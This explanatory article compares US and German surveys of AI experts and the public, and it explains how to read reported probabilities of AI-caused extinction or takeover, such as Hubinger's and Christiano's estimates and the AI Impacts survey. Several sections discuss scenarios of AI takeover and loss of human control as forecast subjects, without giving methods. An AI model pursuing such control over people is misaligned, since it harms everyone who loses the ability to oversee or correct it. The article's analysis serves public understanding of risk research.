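*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and one of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These ranged from NeurIPS, a leading scientific conference on machine learning, to trade events and a conference on fairness in algorithms. Experts had to live in the US and confirm that their work or research related to AI.

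| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
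| Expect fewer jobs in the US | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

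Only 17% of the public expected a positive effect, but most of the rest weren't pessimists. Of the public as a whole, 35% expected a negative effect, 33% expected the good and bad to be equal, and 16% weren't sure. Experts were much more certain. Only 9% of them didn't know whether AI would help or harm them personally, compared with 33% of the public.

Experts and the public held similar views on news, elections and regulation. About one in ten of each group expected AI to be good for elections, while 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected it to be bad for them. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* also reports that privacy was the top worry of both groups, although its experts came from an informal canvass rather than a scientific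 sample.

Experts and the public agree that regulation is too weak, but they differ on some rules. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups about AI with experiences of its own and found that 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of AI researchers.

Pew did its fieldwork more than two years ago, in the summer and autumn of 2024, when 98% of the experts but only a third of the public had used a chatbot. People still cite Pew's figures as if they were new. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, repeats them, so a reporter who cites the 2026 index for the gap is using data from 2024.

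### Newer figures

The best recent comparison comes from a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of these experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, close to Pew's 56%. But 42.0% of the public agreed with them, compared with Pew's 17%, so the gap was about 16 points rather than 39.

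The public probably didn't become that much more hopeful. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned was 11% in 2024 and 9% in 2026. Most of the panel's public members are unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier forecasting research. The results were weighted to match the population, which can correct for differences in age or education but not for an unusual interest in the future. The two surveys may also have offered different answer choices. Pew let people choose "equally positive and negative", and a third of the public did.

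Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's 2024 survey, the public was more worried than experts about losing human connection (57% to 37%). The two surveys used different questions, so the smaller gap could reflect a change in experts' views or the difference in wording.

The gap reversed in the next round, in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

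Pew had found the opposite in 2024, when 35% of the public and only 20% of experts thought it very or extremely likely that AI would cause "major harm to humans". Pew didn't define "major harm", so an expert might expect an AI error in a power grid to kill 50 people within the next 25 years and still not count it, just as few people would say that aviation causes major harm to humans because of one crash. Experts can also expect a disaster and still think AI is good for the country on balance, as many on the panel evidently do. Both rounds took place before the July attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show how it affected either group.

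### Who counts as an expert

Most of the experts Pew surveyed were at an earlier career stage than the famous professors or laboratory heads that a headline about "AI experts" may bring to mind. Of those who answered, 40% were students, 40% were under 30, and 66% worked at a college or university. Pew gave a doctoral student who had co-written a conference paper the same weight as a Turing Award winner.

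Only 12% of the AI experts on Pew's list completed the survey, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to complete it. Pew's panel of the general public has an even lower response rate (3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out), but Pew can weight that sample to match the census. There is no census of AI experts, so Pew did not weight their answers and warned that they represent only the experts who responded.

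The answers vary a good deal within Pew's sample, and the variation by sex is the largest.

| Group | Expect a positive effect on the US | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Male experts | 63% | 11% |
| Female experts | 36% | 24% |
| Experts at companies | 63% | 12% |
| Experts at universities | 55% | 15% |
| Men in the public | 22% | 46% |
| Women in the public | 12% | 55% |

Men made up 74% of the expert sample. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had answered as they did, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive effect from AI instead of 56%. The shortage of women accounts for six or seven points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Most of the gap would remain, since even female experts were three times as likely as women in general to expect a positive effect. Pew's figures don't show why male and female experts differ so much. They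 may work in different parts of the field, or women may have more reason to expect biased systems to treat them badly. Half the male experts thought AI designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% of the female experts did.

Social scientists might give different answers from engineers. Several of Pew's conferences covered ethics, law or social science, but Pew didn't publish separate results for their attendees. The distinction matters most for jobs, because someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know how employers will respond to it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

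Superforecasters, who are experts in prediction rather than in AI, are not consistently more or less worried about AI than specialists are. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people debated the danger. All the worried participants were specialists and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the two groups' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than a hundred. But in the spring of 2026, superforecasters gave a higher probability than the expert panel to a major harmful event, and were also more likely to expect AI to be good for the country.

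Company leaders are the experts the public hears most often, and they are unusual too. Murphy and colleagues' panel forecast far less upheaval than the heads of AI laboratories were warning of. A journalist could therefore report in the same week that experts expect upheaval or that they doubt it, depending on whom the journalist called.

### A German comparison

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person read 15 statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

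| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

As in the US, experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but their average rating of overall value was still slightly below zero. That average depends on the items rated, which included both robots driving cars and AI destroying humanity, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's score.

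The definition of an expert was broad here too, covering anyone with at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience. Only 57 of the 119 described themselves as an expert or a recognised authority.

Brauner and colleagues emphasise that the groups weigh risk differently. Their regression equations predict a person's overall rating of AI from that person's ratings of risk and benefit:

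- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Ten extra points of perceived risk lower an expert's rating of AI's overall value by about 2 points and a layperson's by 3.6. Even so, the gap in overall value comes from disagreement about how risky and useful AI is, not about how much risk should count. Putting the public's average ratings of risk (34.7) and benefit (−5.2) into the experts' equation gives −20.1, close to the public's actual average of −19.7.

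Experts and the public disagreed most about the likelihood of the most dramatic statements. On average, experts rated the likelihood of "AI destroys humanity" at −76, and the public rated it at −20. For AI that humans can no longer control, the averages were −24 for experts and +18 for the public. On other subjects, experts were gloomier. Both groups thought it fairly likely that AI would divide society, but experts rated that outcome much worse (−78, compared with −40). Each statement had only about 25 expert ratings, so small differences on a single statement may be due to chance, but the differences here are large.

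The public's answers about extinction look odd, however. On average, people rated the overall value of AI destroying humanity at −43, on a scale that goes down to −100, and rated being supervised by AI in private life as worse (−51). Few people can believe that supervision is worse than extinction, so some respondents were probably clicking through quickly or staying near the middle of the scale. Doing so would also pull the public's rating of how likely extinction is towards the middle and exaggerate its difference from the experts' rating.

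Petrova (2026) reported the study for the psychology news site PsyPost under the headline *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, which overstates the gap. The two groups' ratings of overall value had a correlation of 0.86 across the 71 statements, so they largely agreed about which developments would be better or worse, and Brauner and colleagues describe the differences as generally small. Petrova mentions that the data come from early 2023, but readers of the journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), could easily assume that the data were three years newer.

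### The argument that public fear is ignorance

The argument from these surveys to public ignorance has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Experts worry less about AI than the public does.
2. They worry less because they know more about AI.
3. What they know is what determines how dangerous AI is.
4. Therefore the public's extra worry is a mistake, and better information would remove it.

Experts worry less than the public about AI in daily life and about jobs, but about as much about false information and bias. The expert panel also thought a deadly or very costly accident was much more likely than the public did. Anyone who argues that public fear of AI comes from ignorance therefore has to specify which fear they mean.

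Knowledge also probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Experts, like heavy users, chose to spend time on AI, so they were probably more favourable towards it than average before they learned anything about it. Similarly, priests have studied theology and are unusually likely to believe in God, but that doesn't show that studying theology convinced them.

Evidence on whether knowledge reduces fear is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. For nanotechnology, Michael Siegrist and colleagues (2007) found that differences between 375 laypeople and 46 experts reflected different values as well as different knowledge.

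Experts and the public may also have different products in mind when they judge AI. In Pew's survey, 79% of experts thought that people in the US interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public said they did. Experts asked about "AI in daily life" may be thinking of maps, spam filters and fraud detection, while other people may be thinking of chatbots and robots. Both are correct uses of the term.

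Experts and the public can answer the same question differently and both be right, because AI may affect them differently. Three-quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, while more of the public expected harm than benefit. AI has given many researchers well-paid work, but translators and call centre workers could lose their jobs to it, and they can see that risk without understanding machine learning. Pew found that 56% of the public were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. Part of that difference may be an accurate view of who will lose their jobs.

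### Dread and unfamiliar risks

Researchers had already studied a similar disagreement over nuclear power. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, put nuclear power first. Risk experts put it 20th, below swimming and bicycles.

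The experts' judgments closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Laypeople could also estimate deaths fairly well when someone asked them to, but they didn't treat "risk" as another word for deaths. Their ratings depended on other qualities of a hazard, which Slovic and his colleagues reduced to two main factors:

- Dread: the hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who benefit.
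- Unfamiliarity: the hazard is new, people can't observe it, science doesn't understand it well, and any harm comes later.

Dread was the most important of these qualities, and the more a hazard had them, the more people wanted the government to regulate it strictly. Slovic thought that laypeople lacked some information, but that their idea of risk was richer than the experts' because it included legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. For example, a person can reasonably object more to a danger that a company imposes on everyone than to an equal danger that climbers choose for themselves.

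Losing control of AI has nearly all of these qualities. It would be catastrophic and involuntary, the technology is new, and even its makers understand little of what happens inside it. Slovic's account predicts that the public will fear it more than a forecast of deaths would justify, even if people have the facts right. When Jacob Coxon accused companies of "gambling with our lives", he was objecting to the lack of consent as much as to the probability of harm.

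The account explains the order of people's fears less well. If dread alone decided that order, extinction would have come first in YouGov's ranking, but it came last. People's fears must also depend on how likely they think each outcome is.

AI experts also have a weaker case than Slovic's experts had on nuclear power, because Slovic's experts could check their judgments against records of deaths. No such records exist for an AI that escapes human control, so a researcher who dismisses the danger is making a forecast, and knowing how to build AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting.

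### Experts' financial stake

Experts may also be optimistic because they earn their living from AI. Pew's comparison of experts at companies and universities partly tests this. If money were the main reason, university experts should be much closer to the public, but 55% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of company experts and 17% of the public. With about 210 company experts in the sample, the 8-point difference between the two groups of experts is barely larger than chance could produce.

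Experts' trust in AI companies differs greatly by employer. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts who worked for companies. Company employees may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employer. Either way, a reporter who wants to know whether a company is careful should not rely only on people it pays.

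University researchers also have a stake in AI. Many of those Pew surveyed were students who might hope for a job at an AI company, and a professor's grants and reputation can depend on the importance of the field. Comparing university and company researchers shows that a company salary explains little of experts' general optimism, but it can't rule out the influence of a broader stake that both groups share.

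### Experts who are more alarmed than the public

An average also doesn't show how afraid some experts are. Hundreds of AI researchers signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

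Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate is more than 10%, is also one of the alarmed experts. Most people who told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival have probably never made such an estimate. But lack of knowledge alone seems a poor explanation for their worry, since Hubinger knows more than they do and is also worried.

These examples show that knowing about AI doesn't always make people calm. They don't show that alarm is typical among experts, since a position can have famous supporters even when most of their colleagues reject it. The hundreds of signatories are also a small part of a field in which Pew found more than 8,000 conference authors and presenters in the US alone.

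### The case for trusting experts

Despite these objections, the record of forecasts supports listening to experts. AI experts forecast more accurately than the public in Benjamin Todd's scoring, and the panel shows the same pattern. In the spring of 2026, its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median member of the public expected this in 2037. By December the strongest systems were often finishing tasks at least that long, so both groups' dates were probably too late, and the public's was further off.

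Experts also distinguish more sharply between dangers. In a study by Brauner and colleagues, academics rated some statements as very risky and others as carrying very little risk, whereas the public rated most of them as fairly risky. Members of the public who thought AI riskier also strongly tended to think it less useful (a correlation of −0.64), but this link was much weaker among experts (−0.30). Many technologies are both useful and dangerous, so the public seem to judge both qualities from a single feeling about AI, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic.

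Slovic's defence of laypeople should not be used to excuse every fear. Someone who objects to self-driving cars because a company imposed them on the town is making a value judgment, and engineers have no special authority over it. But the objection that the cars crash more often than human drivers is a factual claim, and anyone who makes it should change their mind if crash records show otherwise, however much they dislike the company.

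The strongest reply is that people who cite Hinton or Hubinger are also relying on expertise, so they can't consistently treat one researcher's warning as authoritative and thousands of others' optimism as bias. If a stake in the technology makes optimists suspect, a career in AI safety, which depends on there being a danger, should make pessimists suspect too.

The experts' forecasts don't imply that the public should relax, though. The journalist Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale to rank inventions by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The panel's experts' forecasts for AI by 2040 averaged 8.06, and the public's averaged 7.25. If the public adopted the experts' forecasts, people would expect AI to improve sooner, change society more and be more likely to cause a deadly or very expensive accident. They might become more hopeful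 about medicine and the economy, but it is hard to see why they would worry less about accidents.

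## What a reported probability of extinction means

The forecasting panel's 62% was the probability of an accident that kills at least 50 people or does very expensive damage. Journalists more often quote one person's estimate of something far worse. People who work on AI call such an estimate p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A p(doom) of 10% only expresses how strongly someone believes something, although it sounds like a measurement. It also means little unless the person says what would happen, by when and under what conditions.

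### A degree of belief

A researcher who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% is describing a degree of confidence. It is the confidence the researcher would have in drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. A frequency, such as the roughly 10% of people who are left-handed, can be checked by counting, but there are no cases of extinction from AI to count.

Some people's degrees of belief are more accurate than others'. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check them. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported.

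A guess can still be a good reason for alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The article explains that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI company, but people outside hear a safety warning. Both readings can be right, because if an engineer had no crash records and didn't know whether a plane would stay up, passengers would be wise not to board. The article is less helpful when it says researchers "calculate" the risk of extinction, because that suggests a formula.

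### The event, the deadline and the conditions

Lists of p(doom)s usually combine estimates for different events. Axios puts Hinton's figure beside Elon Musk's 20%, Dario Amodei's 10–25% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but warns that some people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which specifies neither an event nor a date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported this as a 25% chance of "a society-ending disaster".

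One person can hold several such estimates. In an April 2023 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that same period. Longterm Wiki highlights the 22% figure in its summary, but a reporter could have presented any of the three as Christiano's p(doom).

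Leaving out the time period can change the meaning just as much. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. A 10% risk in each of those years gives a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter because most people who expect a catastrophe expect it only if someone builds a superintelligence. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence is 80% likely within ten years and, if it arrives, 15% likely to kill everyone. Another thinks it is 20% likely to arrive in that time but 60% likely to kill everyone if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 12% (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12), although they disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

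### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Evan Hubinger's figure, which helped make AI the top story of September 2026, was more complete than most. After writing that "AI could kill all humans", he added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The event is the death of all humans, and the deadline is about September 2036. He stated no condition, so the figure should already allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence or that governments stop it. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

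Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) kept all of this and pointed out that the number was Hubinger's own, not an official Anthropic estimate. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), a short report based on the BBC's, did the same, saying he "personally believed" it.

Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* opened with "There is a more than 10% chance" and named the source only at the end of the sentence, which makes an opinion sound like a finding. The article mentioned the low risk from present models two paragraphs later. Its headline also merged Hubinger's two sentences into a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which strictly means the chance that extinction is possible. Axios wrote that researchers had "acknowledged" a non-zero chance of extinction, though people normally use that verb for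 facts.

### Christiano's "high risk"

Christiano, by then a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of the first lecture at length. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do today, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Human extinction could therefore result from a takeover, but it is not part of his definition.

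A week later he gave more figures on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Constantin (2026) reported them in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

| Event | Deadline | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | Companies build AI as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
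| AI takeover | One year | Developers race without precautions | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | The industry doesn't slow down | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |

The one-third figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, but the 10% apparently isn't. Dividing the 10% by the one-third to get about a 30% chance that a superintelligence would take over therefore mixes two sets of conditions.

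Reporters changed all three parts of the claim. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) kept "high risk" and the three years but left out the definition of a takeover, the coin flip and its condition. Field also described Christiano as "formerly of OpenAI", which is true but omits his seat on the board. Other reporters put the board seat in their headlines, although he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

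Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, changed the time frame for the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so". Wilkins also quoted Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance of a year in which AI prevents people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. The headline left out collateral damage, the mildest of the three.

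Christiano also told the audience that he thought an AI accident was the most likely cause of death "for most people in this room". Gibbs (2026) quoted this in full, but the headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, applied the claim to every reader, including those so old or ill that something else was more likely to kill them. The subtitle of Wells's article made the stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us".

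The most likely cause of death can, however, have a probability below 50%. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada and accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If AI has a probability *x* of killing someone and cancer causes a quarter of the remaining deaths, AI is the most likely cause when *x* > 0.25(1 − *x*), or when *x* is above 20%. Christiano's remark could therefore be true for a person with a 75% chance of dying of something else.

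### The AI Impacts survey

Researchers also collect such estimates from large groups. The best-known figures come from surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports one of these surveys, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in 2023. Each person who was asked about human extinction saw one of three versions of the question.

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from | People | Median | Mean |
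|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so the probability of extinction from that cause should be no higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general. The specialists' median estimate for it was twice as high. Specialists don't seem immune to the mistake YouGov's respondents had made about nuclear weapons.

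A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave that figure or less and at least half gave it or more, not that researchers agree on 5%. For the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean to more than three times the median. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least 10%.

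Journalists can report these results accurately in several ways, but it is easy to get them wrong. In March 2023, an opinion article in The New York Times said that more than 700 researchers had taken the 2022 survey and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. But only 162 people answered the version of the question with a median of 10%. Another 149 answered a more general version, with a median of 5%.

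Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that only 15% of the people they contacted took part. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to think about it.

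The same question can get a very different answer from another group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study from Harvard, put a version of it to people attending a debate, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range. They had chosen to attend, and they had to pick from ranges instead of writing a number. The question also included an added remark about AI being "unimpeded", which changes the conditions they were asked to judge.

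### The forecasting tournament and the expert panel

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether people would agree about the risk of human extinction if they debated it. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading others. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median estimates. The specialists put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6% from all causes and 3% from AI, while the superforecasters put it at 1% and 0.38%.

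*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's mind. Medians also don't show how far apart individual estimates were. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction by AI, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

The two groups' forecasting records don't settle which is more likely to be right about extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard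 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Both groups may have underestimated the danger from AI too, but they could equally have been right about it.

The institute's newer panel, whose accident forecasts were more pessimistic than the public's, began in 2025. Its first results showed that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed about the speed. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of progress. The institute first reported the answers as if they were probabilities of each pace, then corrected its report after readers noticed the error (see the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*). The two can differ because the panellists will all be looking back at the same outcome. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely might still predict that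 hardly anyone on the panel will choose "rapid", since progress will probably have been slower.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports panellists' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
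|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one, so a headline that gives either figure without its scenario would be wrong. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. AI's results in mathematics and its growing share of research during 2026 already go beyond the slow scenario, so the figures in the left-hand column probably understate what these experts would now expect.

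Hubinger's view is also unusual compared with the panel's. He put the chance that everyone would die by 2036 at more than 10%. The panel's median forecast for a much smaller catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, even assuming rapid progress, though the experts made their forecasts before the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the answer scale changes the answer

The full report on the 2022 tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), describes a survey of the public in which 912 college graduates gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included getting tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

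| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, which new evidence about AI can't explain. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "2%" because it is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100. After reading about lightning and presidents, the same person may look for odds with many zeros. The researchers changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

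Sceptics can fairly use this against high estimates from the public. A poll in which the average person gives AI a 2% chance of ending humanity may have measured little more than the habit of choosing small whole percentages. But the low estimates aren't more trustworthy. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century. If that is roughly right, 1 in 15 million is far too low for all causes of extinction combined. The examples may have lowered people's answers, as the percentages had raised them.

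Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, but that training with numbers could reduce it. Even a much weaker effect, one that lowered the specialists' 3% by a factor of 1,000, would bring it down to about 1 in 33,000. People like Hubinger, who have thought about the question for years, are less likely to change their answer because of the format, although this doesn't make the answer correct.

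### Are numbers better than words?

Critics object that p(doom)s are guesses that journalists report as knowledge. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that reporters "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". Reporters who print a figure should ask where it came from, but Jones gives Hubinger's as 10%, omitting the qualifiers "more than" and "personally". Jones also says there is no evidence of AI improving itself, which ignores how much of the work of building new models AI already does.

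In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the objection more carefully. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic:

- Induction uses past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes. No past cases resemble extinction by AI closely enough.
- Deduction uses a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they work out an asteroid's path. No such theory exists for AI.
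- Subjective estimation uses the forecaster's own judgment, and a sceptic has no reason to adopt someone else's judgment without a relevant record of success.

Their target is government policy, and they have no objection to such forecasts as research or as a help to private decisions.

The fact that extinction would be a unique event doesn't by itself rule out giving it a probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that every event is unique in some way, and they show how people can forecast one-off political events more accurately. Replacing numbers with words also discards useful information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events into broad groups like those that words such as "likely" describe, and the forecasts became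 consistently less accurate. For example, if someone gave 90% to an event that then happened, the squared error is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. Rounding the forecast to 70% raises the error to 0.09.

Those forecasts were about events whose outcomes people soon knew. So the study shows that putting a forecast into words can lose real information, but it doesn't show that a p(doom) contains any. The case for reporting the number is that a word conceals even more of what the speaker thinks. Hubinger could call extinction "possible", and so could someone who puts it at 1 in 30 million. Christiano's "high risk" is also ambiguous, because surgeons might call a 10% chance of death high while gamblers would call a 10% chance of winning low. His "coin flip" lets people see how much they disagree with him and ask why.

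Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still gives a reporter good reason not to average different people's p(doom)s or to treat a change from 10% to 12% as news. It is more useful to ask what evidence would make the person halve the number. A report with room for comparison could add the expert panel's median, with its milder event and later date. When there is room for only one sentence, Hubinger's estimate could read:

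Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. This figure is his personal judgment, not a calculation. He said the risk comes mainly from a future superintelligence, not from today's models.

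## Whether coverage changes fears or distracts from present harms

Critics of media coverage of AI extinction risk say it makes people more afraid and takes attention away from present harms such as fraud, bias and lost jobs. Either claim could be true without the other. A reader might finish a story about rogue AI agents more worried about extinction and just as worried about fraud as before. An editor might drop an investigation of a biased hiring program to make room for the same story, even if it made no reader more afraid.

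### Why trends can't settle either claim

In the months after ChatGPT's release, Americans became more worried about AI and the number of articles about it rose fast. The articles may have frightened people, ChatGPT itself may have caused both the worry and the articles, or editors may have been responding to worries their readers already had.

Fortune (2026) suggests that public hostility to AI preceded the news coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI to help it spread. By the time Coxon posted his warning, polls had been finding majority opposition to data centres for about six months. If that hostility helped the warning spread, public opinion partly determined how much coverage it received.

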